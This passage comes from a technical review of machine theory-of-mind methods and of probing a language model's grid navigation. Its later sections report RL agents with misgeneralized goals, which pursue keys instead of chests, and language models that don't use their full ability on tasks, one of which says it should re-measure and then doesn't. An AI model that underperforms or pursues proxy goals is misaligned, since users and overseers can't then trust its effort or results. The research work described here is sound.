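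The inefficient-agent task shows how the two standards can conflict. The video transformer scores worst on it, at 34%, but Hein and Diepold point out that treating both agents as efficient is closer to what the infants seemed to do. Inverse planning scores 97% by learning from the detours, which makes sense if the agent really is inefficient. If the agent was instead avoiding something the observer couldn't see, expecting efficiency, as the infants seemed to, would better predict its movements in a new grid.

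In Nguyen and Gonzalez's grids, the agent takes one of the objects, so a researcher can compare an observer's predictions with both people's predictions and the agent's actual choice. Their model is about as accurate as people, so it is often wrong. They consider this useful because a model that reproduces people's mistakes could help determine what advice to give them. They add that predicting as people do can be harder than predicting optimally. Someone who only wanted to know where the agent was going would prefer a more accurate observer, even if its predictions were unlike a person's.

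A mismatch between an observer's expectations and people's can still indicate where the observer will go wrong. The network that scored 26% on preferences predicts that agents will return to the same places. That prediction would be right for an agent that patrols a corner, but wrong for one that wants a ball someone has moved out of that corner. If most of the agents the network will meet are pursuing objects, the infants' expectation that agents do so is also more accurate, and the network's low score is a reason not to rely on it.

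## Observers that state the beliefs, desires or programs they infer

ToMnet summarises an agent as an embedding, a list of numbers with no set meaning, so Rabinowitz and colleagues had to work out afterwards what the embeddings had captured. More recent observers output something people can read, such as the agent's beliefs and desires, a short computer program, or a list of possible goals with a probability for each. Someone can then change one stated belief and see how the prediction changes, which is useful only if the prediction depends on what the observer outputs.

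### Desires and beliefs on a street map

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues simulated pedestrians on a graph of streets rather than a grid. The graph has 24 destinations, four in each of six categories: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home.

Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among the categories and among the places in each. All the places are open, but each pedestrian believes that certain ones are closed. For each trip, the simulator draws a category, then a place in that category that the pedestrian believes is open, and sends the pedestrian there by a route close to the shortest.

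Suppose a pedestrian wants food on 40% of its trips, and divides those trips among four cafés in the proportions 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The second café then gets 12% of all its trips. If the pedestrian thinks the first café is closed, it divides the food trips among the other three in the same relative proportions, and the second café gets 24% of all trips.

The observer is a neural network that receives the paths of a pedestrian's ten earlier trips, five most recent trips, and current trip so far. It uses the earlier trips to estimate how much the pedestrian wants to go to each place. It estimates the pedestrian's beliefs by comparing the earlier trips with the recent ones, since someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it has closed.

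A goal predictor then receives the 24 desire estimates, the 24 belief estimates and a summary of the current path. The 48 estimates are its only information about past trips, a restriction that Doering and colleagues call a bottleneck. This bottleneck fixes what the numbers are supposed to mean, whereas ToMnet's limited how much information its numbers could carry. The network trained on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians, with the simulator's true desires, beliefs and goals as labels. In the tests, it received only paths.

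### Ahead of a Bayesian planner halfway, far behind at the end

The table shows how often each observer's first choice among the 24 destinations was correct.

| Observer | Halfway, familiar pedestrians | Halfway, new pedestrians | Whole path, familiar pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 12.3% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| Current path only | 28.0% | 26.5% | 44.4% |
| All trips, no mental-state labels | 31.5% | 28.8% | 45.8% |
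| All trips, labels, no bottleneck | 31.5% | 27.5% | 47.9% |
| All trips, labels and bottleneck | 36.3% | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| Informed Bayesian planner | 34.8% | 40.4% | 93.1% |

The planner in the last row uses Bayes' rule with a softmax model of movement, and its prior comes from how often the pedestrian visited each place on the ten earlier trips. Doering and colleagues treat its accuracy as an approximate upper bound, but the network with the bottleneck scores slightly higher halfway along the path.

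Halfway through a trip, several destinations still fit the path, so the prior matters a lot, and the planner's prior is crude. It smooths the visit counts so that no place has zero probability. If it does this by adding one visit to each place, a café with four of the ten visits gets a prior of only 5/34, or 15%. The network can learn from its training trips how strong people's preferences tend to be, and it had trained on the same 15 pedestrians. With new pedestrians, the planner leads by four points. The network's lead with familiar ones is about seven trips out of 480, which is weak evidence of better inference.

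The whole path includes the destination, so an observer that sees all of it could get every trip right by naming the place where the path stops. The planner comes close to this because it models pedestrians as taking nearly direct routes. The network does worse because it averages its summaries of all the points along the path. On a 40-step trip, the last point contributes about a fortieth of the average, and nothing marks it as the end. The last point's small weight also explains why the learned observers' accuracy dips over the last tenth of the path.

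The model without the bottleneck is a control with the same inputs and mental-state labels as the full model. Its goal predictor uses the network's internal summaries of past trips instead of the stated desires and beliefs. The full model beats it in all three columns of the table, which may mean that stating the beliefs and desires improves prediction.

A second set of training runs, with five random starting points for each network, contradicts this. The control averaged 25.3% and the model with the bottleneck 19.6%. In a version of the simulation with more false beliefs, the two were about equal. Doering and colleagues therefore argue that the bottleneck reduces accuracy only slightly and lets a researcher edit the stated desires and beliefs. They don't claim that it makes predictions more accurate.

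### Whether the stated beliefs do any work

The observer is poor at detecting false beliefs. On average, a pedestrian believes that about three of the 24 places are closed. The observer's F1 score for these closures is 33%. F1 combines the share of believed closures that the observer finds with the share of its reported closures that are correct. Doering and colleagues point out that an observer that called every place open would score 0%. But calling every place closed would score about 24%.

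The observer's belief estimates are right for 76% of places overall, below the 86% it would get by calling every place open. Its training penalised missed closures heavily, so it reports too many. If the two figures describe the same predictions, it reports about five closures per trip, of which only one or two are correct.

Five recent trips are weak evidence of what a pedestrian believes. If a pedestrian makes 20% of its trips to one café and thinks it is open, there is a 33% chance that none of five trips goes there. Seeing no trips to the café therefore only triples the odds that the pedestrian believes it is closed. For a place that normally gets 4% of the pedestrian's trips, the odds rise by less than a quarter.

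Doering and colleagues think the score was low mainly because false beliefs were rare in the training data. When they added many more, F1 on the test trips rose from 39% to 52%. However, closures were then so common that calling every place closed would have scored 46%. The observer's advantage over that answer shrank from about 15 points to less than 7, so the higher score doesn't show that the observer got better at inferring beliefs.

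They also edited the stated desires and beliefs while keeping the current path fixed. Halfway along the path, replacing a pedestrian's stated desires with an equal preference for the four places in another category raised the predicted probability of that category by 34 percentage points.

To test beliefs, the researchers marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. The probability of the destination fell by 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. When they treated each pedestrian, rather than each trip, as one observation, only the drop for new pedestrians was clearly significant.

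Both effects are far too small. In this simulation, a pedestrian never sets out for a place it thinks is closed, so that place's probability should have fallen to zero. Even for an observer that gave all 24 places the same probability, that would have been a drop of 4.2 percentage points.

The goal predictor may have learned to discount the belief estimates because they are often wrong. If about a quarter of reported closures are correct, as the figures above imply, pedestrians will often have walked to places that the network had marked as closed. With estimates this unreliable, an ideal predictor would lower the probability that a marked place is the goal by about a fifth.

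Two other tests suggest that the stated beliefs contribute little to the predictions. Doering and colleagues trained a version of the model without beliefs or recent trips, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the full model's. Shuffling the stated beliefs so that they no longer matched the trip also left the predictions almost unchanged. Removing desires, however, lowered accuracy substantially.

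Doering and colleagues reply that false beliefs are rare in this simulation, so even a good belief estimate would rule out few destinations. They say the channel is meant to answer questions that the version without beliefs can't represent, such as where a pedestrian would go if it thought the library was closed. This is a fair reason to include the channel, but its answers also have to be correct.

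They checked this by making the same edits in the simulator and seeing where the pedestrian would then go. In the main setting, with few false beliefs, the observer's new first choice matched the simulator's in 8–10% of cases for both belief and desire edits. Random guessing among 24 places would match 4% of the time. After belief edits, the original destination's average probability didn't fall. With more false beliefs in training, the match rate rose to around 20% after desire edits but stayed at 6–8% after belief edits.

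For this simulation, a hand-written rule would handle belief edits better than the goal predictor does. The rule would remove the closed place from the stated desires, divide its probability among the other places in its category, and then weigh the result against the path. The goal predictor had to learn this rule from examples in which the stated beliefs were mostly unreliable.

The labels at least let researchers discover the problem. *HiVAE* (2026), an earlier model from the same group, arranges its hidden variables in three levels meant to correspond to beliefs, desires and intentions, but learns them without such labels. On 100,000 simulated walks over a campus map, it predicted goals better than the models it was compared with, and using all three levels worked better than using one or two. This shows that the extra levels help with prediction, but not that any of them represents a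 belief.

### Describing an agent as a program

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) present ROTE, an observer that describes an agent's behaviour as a routine written in Python and leaves out beliefs and desires. They point out that we can predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing without knowing where she is going, because people usually follow a routine of waiting for the green light and then crossing.

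ROTE gives a language model a record of the agent's moves and asks it for up to 30 programs that could have produced them. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action it predicts and splits the remaining ε equally among the other five actions in the grid. With ε = 0.1, the observed action has a probability of 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.02 under one that didn't, so each correct prediction multiplies a program's odds against one that got that step wrong by 45.

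The prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, so it generally favours shorter programs. If each token has an average probability of 0.75, a program that is 13 tokens longer has to predict about one more step correctly to offset its lower prior. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs and combines their predictions according to each program's weight.

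This is a much richer version of the device hypothesis in the balloon test, because a Python program can keep track of its place in a routine. Such a program can also contain a planner, so ROTE doesn't distinguish agents from devices, although its instructions to the language model favour fixed routines.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a 10 × 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten agents. Some patrolled the border or snaked up and down the grid, while others searched for the shortest path to a block and carried it somewhere. After watching 20 steps, the observer predicted the next ten or so, seeing the true state before each prediction. Ten people also played their own versions of the routines. A separate test used agents built on language models that did chores in a simulated house. In that test, the observer had to predict only which tool the agent would use next.

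The table gives the best result for each method across three small language models. In automated inverse planning, the language model proposes goals and beliefs, and the program then calculates which best explain the moves.

| Agents | Automated inverse planning | Asking the language model directly | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, in the grid | 20% | 34% | 52% |
| People, in the grid | 16% | 18% | 33% |
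| Language-model agents doing chores | 5% | 33% | 54% |

ROTE also beat a network trained to copy the agents' actions. But the comparison puts inverse planning at a disadvantage. Guessing among the six possible actions would be right 17% of the time, so the automated version hardly worked in the grid, and it scored zero with two of the three language models. A planner written by hand for this grid, like those in the maze experiments, would be a stronger baseline for the agents that fetch blocks.

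ROTE was about as accurate as the 25 people who made similar predictions, although the people had also seen three earlier paths by the same agent. ROTE did better on some repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, but people were much better at predicting players who were patrolling clockwise or carrying pink blocks to a corner.

ROTE's first prediction is slow because it has to write the programs, but later ones are fast because it only has to run them. Asking a language model directly requires a new answer at every step. Over 30 predictions, ROTE's total time grew far more slowly than that of the other methods based on language models. ROTE also reused the programs, with the same weights, to predict the same agent in a new grid. It predicted the agent better than any rival method did there, though less well than in the original grid.

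A readable program can still explain an agent's movements badly, because the observer can identify walls and blocks correctly and write code that runs, yet miss the agent's routine altogether. In one example from Jha and colleagues, the program makes the agent pick up a block if it is standing on one and otherwise move to a random free cell. In another, the language model summarizes a patrolling agent's movement as essentially random exploration.

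### Learning to name goals without labels

The street-map observer needed to be told the true beliefs and desires during training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model that also reads images to infer goals without such labels. The model proposes several hypotheses mᵢ and gives each a probability qᵢ. Its reward is

Σ qᵢ [ln P(actions | mᵢ) + ln P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

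The first sum rewards putting probability on hypotheses that are plausible beforehand and make the observed actions likely. The second is the entropy of the model's answer, which rewards spreading probability across hypotheses.

Suppose two goals are equally plausible beforehand, and the observed moves have a probability of 0.08 under the first and 0.02 under the second. Bayes' rule gives the goals probabilities of 80% and 20%. Without the prior term, which is the same for every answer, the reward for stating exactly these probabilities is −2.30. The reward is −2.53 if the model either puts all its probability on the first goal or splits it evenly. Training therefore pushes the model towards the Bayesian answer without labels for the correct goal.

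In the grid, a hand-written planner supplies the probability of the actions. MindZero therefore needs a model of how goals lead to actions, though it needs no labelled goals. In effect, the language model learns to give a planner's answer without running one, much as ToMnet does most of its computation during training.

The grid has 10 × 10 cells, up to 20 obstacles and eight coloured objects. A simulated person wants to put two of the objects side by side, which gives 28 possible pairs. The observer sees a picture of the path so far and answers a question with two options. For example, if the person intends to put something next to the yellow square, is he more likely to pick up the orange square or the green one? Zhang and colleagues used 2,400 questions for training and 300 for testing.

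| Observer | Correct | Trillion operations per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model | 37.7% | 3.6 |
| The same, tracking several hypotheses in text | 50.3% | 31.0 |
| The same, with automated inverse planning | 49.3% | 344.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | not public |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7% | not public |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after MindZero training | 95.0% | 3.6 |

Training improves the model greatly, and the trained model needs about a hundredth of the computation of automated inverse planning, not counting the computation for training. The untrained model scored 37.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been making systematic mistakes or giving unusable answers.

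The other observers hadn't trained on this grid, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing the language model with the planner that supplied the rewards would be more informative. The planner could score every goal directly because there are only 28 pairs of objects, and the difference in accuracy would show how much the language model lost by learning to imitate it.

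Zhang and colleagues also used the inferred goals to control a helper that fetches one of the two objects. With MindZero's small model, the person finished 23% faster, while helpers that relied on untrained models saved almost no time. GPT-5.2 changed its guess so often that its helper kept turning round. But only MindZero's instructions included the fact that the person always picks up the nearer object first, so the size of the difference doesn't come from training alone.

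In a simulated house, where there are many more possible goals, a large language model replaced the planner and judged how plausible each goal was and how well it explained the actions. Without the plausibility judgement, the model inferring the goals could raise its reward by listing every object in the house as part of the goal, since almost any action would then fit. Removing this judgement lowered the helper's speedup from 19.1% to 17.0%. Allowing only one hypothesis lowered the speedup to 10.3%. Removing the entropy term lowered it to 5.2%, because the model then became confident too early.

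In a test with real people, twelve students did chores in the simulated house about 20% faster with MindZero as the helper. They were 3% faster with the same small model before training and 23% faster with Gemini 3 Flash, but the difference between MindZero and Gemini wasn't significant. On a separate set of questions about people's beliefs and goals in a house, MindZero's best score was 77.8%, slightly below the 80.2% for automated inverse planning with Gemini 3 Flash. MindZero's main advantage there was its low cost.

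### What each observer has to assume

Suppose a robot patrols the walls of a room. The street-map observer would have to explain each trip by one of 24 known destinations, and MindZero, as trained in the grid, would have to output two objects as the goal. ROTE could describe the patrol exactly if its language model generated the right program. If the agent is instead carrying a blue block to a red one and someone moves the red block, MindZero's stated goal still applies, and a planner can work out the new route. A program would predict the new route only if it searched for the red block rather than repeating a fixed sequence of turns.

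Doering and colleagues' observer depends most on having the possible answers in advance. It also needs labels for what people believe, which records of real journeys don't contain. Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as travellers changing their route only after a transport company announces a disruption. Such a change would show that the announcement affected the travellers' beliefs, but the evidence about any one person would be noisy.

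In the house, MindZero relies on what a language model has learned about how people normally behave. Zhang and colleagues give the example of putting an apple in the dishwasher, which the model rates as a very implausible goal. Such ratings rule out many silly hypotheses, but they would also make it hard for MindZero to infer the goal of someone who really did want to do this.

ROTE can represent odd behaviour more easily, but Jha and colleagues checked its programs only by whether they predicted actions. One of their scripted agents patrols the corners of the grid and has a penalty for touching coloured blocks, so it often leaves the border to go round them. A program that follows the border and steps round blocks could predict most of its moves without representing the penalty. But if the only way round a block were very long, an agent that weighs the penalty against the detour might walk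 over the block, which the program would not predict.

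## Watching a language model cross a grid

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the agent's goal or trained the agent on a known reward. Arghal and colleagues instead watched a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which they prompted to go from A to G in as few steps as possible. They compared the model's moves with optimal ones and examined its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes.

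GPT-OSS-20B is a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. It is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs.

### Three thousand walks

At every step, the model received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell. It reasoned in words and then named one of four moves. Each grid was a square with 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side and had one of six wall densities, from 0 (open ground) to 1 (a maze without loops). Arghal and colleagues made ten random grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times in each grid. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest path required.

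The main measure was accuracy, the share of moves that a planner would count as optimal. The second was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's choices in each cell and a policy that picks evenly among the best moves. The divergence penalises harmless preferences between equally good moves. A model that always picks the same one of two such moves is 100% accurate, but its divergence is about 0.22, where the maximum is 0.69.

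Accuracy fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% on open ground to 67% in mazes. It also fell with distance from the goal, roughly linearly over the first 20 steps. But after adjustment for grid size and density, distance mattered mainly in the two largest sizes.

Some of the drop in accuracy in mazes comes from their structure. A random walker would score nearly 50% on open ground, where two of the four moves are usually right, but only 25% in a maze without loops, where one move is right. The model scores 67% in mazes, which is far better than chance but still too low to reach the goal reliably. If every wrong move is a step backwards, an agent with that accuracy gains one cell every three moves, and it would need an accuracy of 83% to arrive within the time limit. Arghal and colleagues had also set the model to reason only briefly, because otherwise it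 failed to finish reasoning in large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens. Letting it reason for longer might have prevented some of the errors.

They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected accuracy or how often the model reached the goal. The smallest of the eight p-values was 0.18. This rules out an agent like the random right-mover, which would do well in some grids and badly in their mirror images.

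The model seems to have a directional habit that its reasoning corrects. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the model had to choose a move before reasoning. It gave the move it later chose after reasoning a probability of 66% when that move was a step to the right, but only 14% when it was a step up or down. The researchers used a single layout, so the habit may be specific to that grid.

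### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues next added a key to the grid, in three layouts. In the first, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent needs the key. The second has no door. In the third, two routes to the goal are equally short, and a useless key lies on one of them. Each layout had about 100 runs of up to 30 moves.

| | Locked door | Key but no door | Two equal routes |
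|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% |
| Optimal moves | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% |

An observer who saw only the first layout couldn't tell whether the model wanted the key for its own sake or as a means to the goal, because both would produce the same path. When the door is removed, the model usually ignores the key, which suggests that the key was mostly a means, but the model still picks up the key in 17% of runs.

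In this second layout, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. This is less striking given that about half of all random mistakes would also go towards the key, since nearly every step takes an agent either closer to a given cell or further from it. Mistakes were also rare, making up fewer than 3% of the model's moves.

In the third layout, collecting the key takes no extra steps, and the model took it two times out of three. This would be stronger evidence of attraction to keys if we knew how often the model took the same route when there was no key on it. Arghal and colleagues ran that comparison but report only its success rate (75.5%), its accuracy, and how far the paired paths overlapped. They suggest that the key lowered the success rate, but the difference is about four runs in a hundred, well within what chance could produce.

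Suppose an observer takes the numbers at face value and applies the softmax rule to whole plans, with the key having some value to the model:

two equal routes: β × value of key = ln(67.3 / 32.7) ≈ 0.72

key but no door: β × (value of key − cost of detour) = ln(17 / 83) ≈ −1.59

Subtracting gives β × detour penalty ≈ 2.31, so the key is worth about 31% of the detour. If the detour takes six steps, the model would take about two extra steps to get a key. This observer would conclude that the model wants to reach the goal and likes keys a little. The calculation assumes the same β in both layouts, which is doubtful because the model moved much more accurately in one than in the other.

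The paths also can't show whether the model collects the key for its own sake or to open a door. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in many games. But their prompt for these experiments explains at some length how keys and doors work, and stresses that the agent needs the key to open a door. A model that failed to recognize that there was no door would also fetch the key. Adding a second useless key would help to separate these explanations, because an agent that collected keys only to get through a door would have no reason to collect both.

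Agents trained by reinforcement learning have shown a stronger version of this behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent rewarded only for opening chests, each of which needs a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When this ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) works out which layouts could have exposed this. An agent that also values keys for themselves behaves almost like one that wants only chests when there are three keys and ten chests, but it makes long detours that the other agent wouldn't when there are ten keys and three chests.

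### Reading a map from the activations

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Their main probe receives the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has begun to reason, along with the coordinates of one cell. It classifies that cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open ground or padding outside the grid. Running the probe on every cell produces a decoded map.

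A probe with one hidden layer labelled about 70% of cells correctly, while a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got 20–39% right. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

The decoded map marks far too many cells as goals. In the largest grids, the probe recognised 87% of goal cells, but only 7% of the cells it labelled as goals were correct, so it labelled about a dozen cells per grid as goals. Some of this error probably comes from the training. Arghal and colleagues repeated examples of the rarer kinds of cell until they were as common as the most frequent kind, so goals made up a far larger share of the training examples than of the cells in a grid.

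A fairer test is to take only the most probable cell. On this measure, Arghal and colleagues identified the agent's exact cell 83% of the time in the smallest grids and 40% in the largest. For the goal, the figures were 80% and 20%. The average error stayed below two cells at every grid size.

A different probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, in an attempt to decode its plan. Using activations from before the model's reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% and 0.1%.

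Random guessing is a weak baseline for five moves because agents often walk in straight lines. If an agent repeats its previous move 70% of the time, an observer who picks a direction at random and predicts it for all five moves will get them all right 6% of the time. Arghal and colleagues had the probe predict all the moves together so that it couldn't base each guess on the one before, but it could still learn to predict the same direction for all five moves. The result is good evidence that the activations contain the next move and weaker evidence that they contain a plan.

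### When a wrong move fits the map

Arghal and colleagues worked out the optimal moves on both the decoded map and the true grid to see whether false beliefs could explain the model's wrong moves.

| Wall density | Optimal on the true grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | none to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
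| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five grid sizes, 58% of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal.

Some wrong moves would fit any wrong map by chance. If the probe placed the agent and the goal at random, a given move would be optimal nearly half the time on open ground and a quarter of the time in a maze. The 88% in sparse grids is well above chance, but the 37% in mazes isn't far above it, and the model made most of its mistakes in mazes.

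The true grid also explains the model's moves better than the decoded map does at every density but one. Most moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, 87% in the smallest grids and 61% in the largest. In those cases, the probe had probably misread the model. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but if a move counts as explained when any candidate justifies it, adding candidates can only improve the fit.

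Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, reached a different conclusion about the same model's mistakes. Their grids were only 5 × 5, and the model saw just the four cells next to it, plus a record of what it had already seen. They trained a linear probe to rank the four moves by how far each would leave the model from the goal, given the walls discovered so far. In 37.5% of states, GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse move even though the probe could read the best one from its activations. The model and the probe were both wrong in only 0.2% of states. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern.

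Almost all of the model's mistakes in that grid happened when the probe could extract the information needed to avoid them. This is evidence that false beliefs don't explain most failures, at least in small grids, but it doesn't show that the model had computed the best move. Luo and colleagues trained the probe with the correct answers from 1,200 maps, so it may have learned to combine facts about positions and walls that the model represented only separately.

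### After the model has reasoned

When Arghal and colleagues used activations from the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the prompt, the share of cells the map probe labelled correctly fell from 75% to 60%. The plan probe got the next move right 66% of the time, up from 41.5%, but it did better on sequences of five or more moves with the activations from before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the whole grid to choosing the next step.

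Okcu and colleagues found the same loss of detail in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. Their probe identified the agent's exact cell 35% of the time before the model reasoned and 13% of the time afterward. The model may still be able to recover the lost detail, since the text of the grid remains in its prompt and its later layers can attend to it.

They also applied inverse reinforcement learning to the model, fitting a value for each cell to explain its moves. In cells not used for fitting, these values predicted 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. In a separate grid of four rooms, fitting values to a planner's moves instead of the model's, using the same activations, raised accuracy from 45% to 96%. They take this to mean that the activations contain a clearer ranking of good moves than the model's behaviour shows. But a planner's moves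 are also easier to predict, because the model samples its moves and can choose differently in the same cell.

Okcu and colleagues then used the fitted values and the decoded position to calculate how much value the model lost by not taking the best move for its apparent beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after. The model's choices therefore seem to become more consistent as it reasons, even though its position becomes harder to decode. The comparison is rough because the researchers fitted separate values for the moves before and after reasoning, and each set predicted fewer than half of the moves.

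### Unable, or not trying

Accuracy can't show whether a model that gets lost in a maze is unable to find the way or isn't making much effort, and nor can the earlier behavioural scores. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues therefore measure how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

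A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it failed, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

They tested this with simulated blocks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so it needs to average several. To find out how well the model can measure, they also had it estimate one block's height in a separate task. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors as the model did in that task and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

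With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm, the model's score is (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6. Against a perfect builder, the score would be 0.48, but part of that shortfall comes from poor measuring ability.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now old, in March and April 2025. Most didn't use their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. One measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap somewhat but didn't close it. The models ranked in roughly the same order across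 four different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

A low score could still have more than one cause. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. Such a model resembles the agents in the ToMnet experiments that received a high penalty for each step. It may have the goal of building the tower but also a tendency to avoid extra measurements. The method also assumes that models put more effort into small tasks than large ones. A model that put equally little effort into both would appear less capable than it is, and would get a high score.

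Okcu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B questions that were somewhat like these smaller tasks. They took 33 states in which the model had tended to fail and asked it whether each neighbouring cell was a wall. It answered 94% correctly. For three decisions in which it had walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The model could therefore recognise those walls, but three cases are very few, and the questions may have made it check something it had overlooked when choosing its move.

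### Readable information that the model may not use

A probe can show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching can test whether the model does, by copying activations from one run into another. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal so that a different move became optimal, then copied activations from the altered grid into the model's run on the original one. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the end of the prompt, where they had decoded the map from the activations, but copying every layer at once did. The model may keep the same information in several layers, so that replacing one copy has no effect.

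Luo and colleagues first pushed the activations in the direction their probe used for reading, which had little consistent effect. They had more success after measuring how activations naturally differ when one move is better than another, and pushing in that direction instead. In 100 test grids, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's successes from 58 to 64 and those of the smallest Qwen model from 14 to 30. Their program also replaced any move into a known wall with a better one, which may account for some of the gain.

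The model's written reasoning had a much larger effect on its choices. Okcu and colleagues gave the model a grid and the beginning of its reasoning about a different state, where it had chosen another move, then made it answer immediately. It gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and only 13–17% to the move it had originally chosen for the grid it was shown. An observer who can read the reasoning therefore has evidence about what drives the next move, but that evidence comes late. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the text eventually settled on a move, the model's preference had stabilised before the text did, typically by about 520 tokens.
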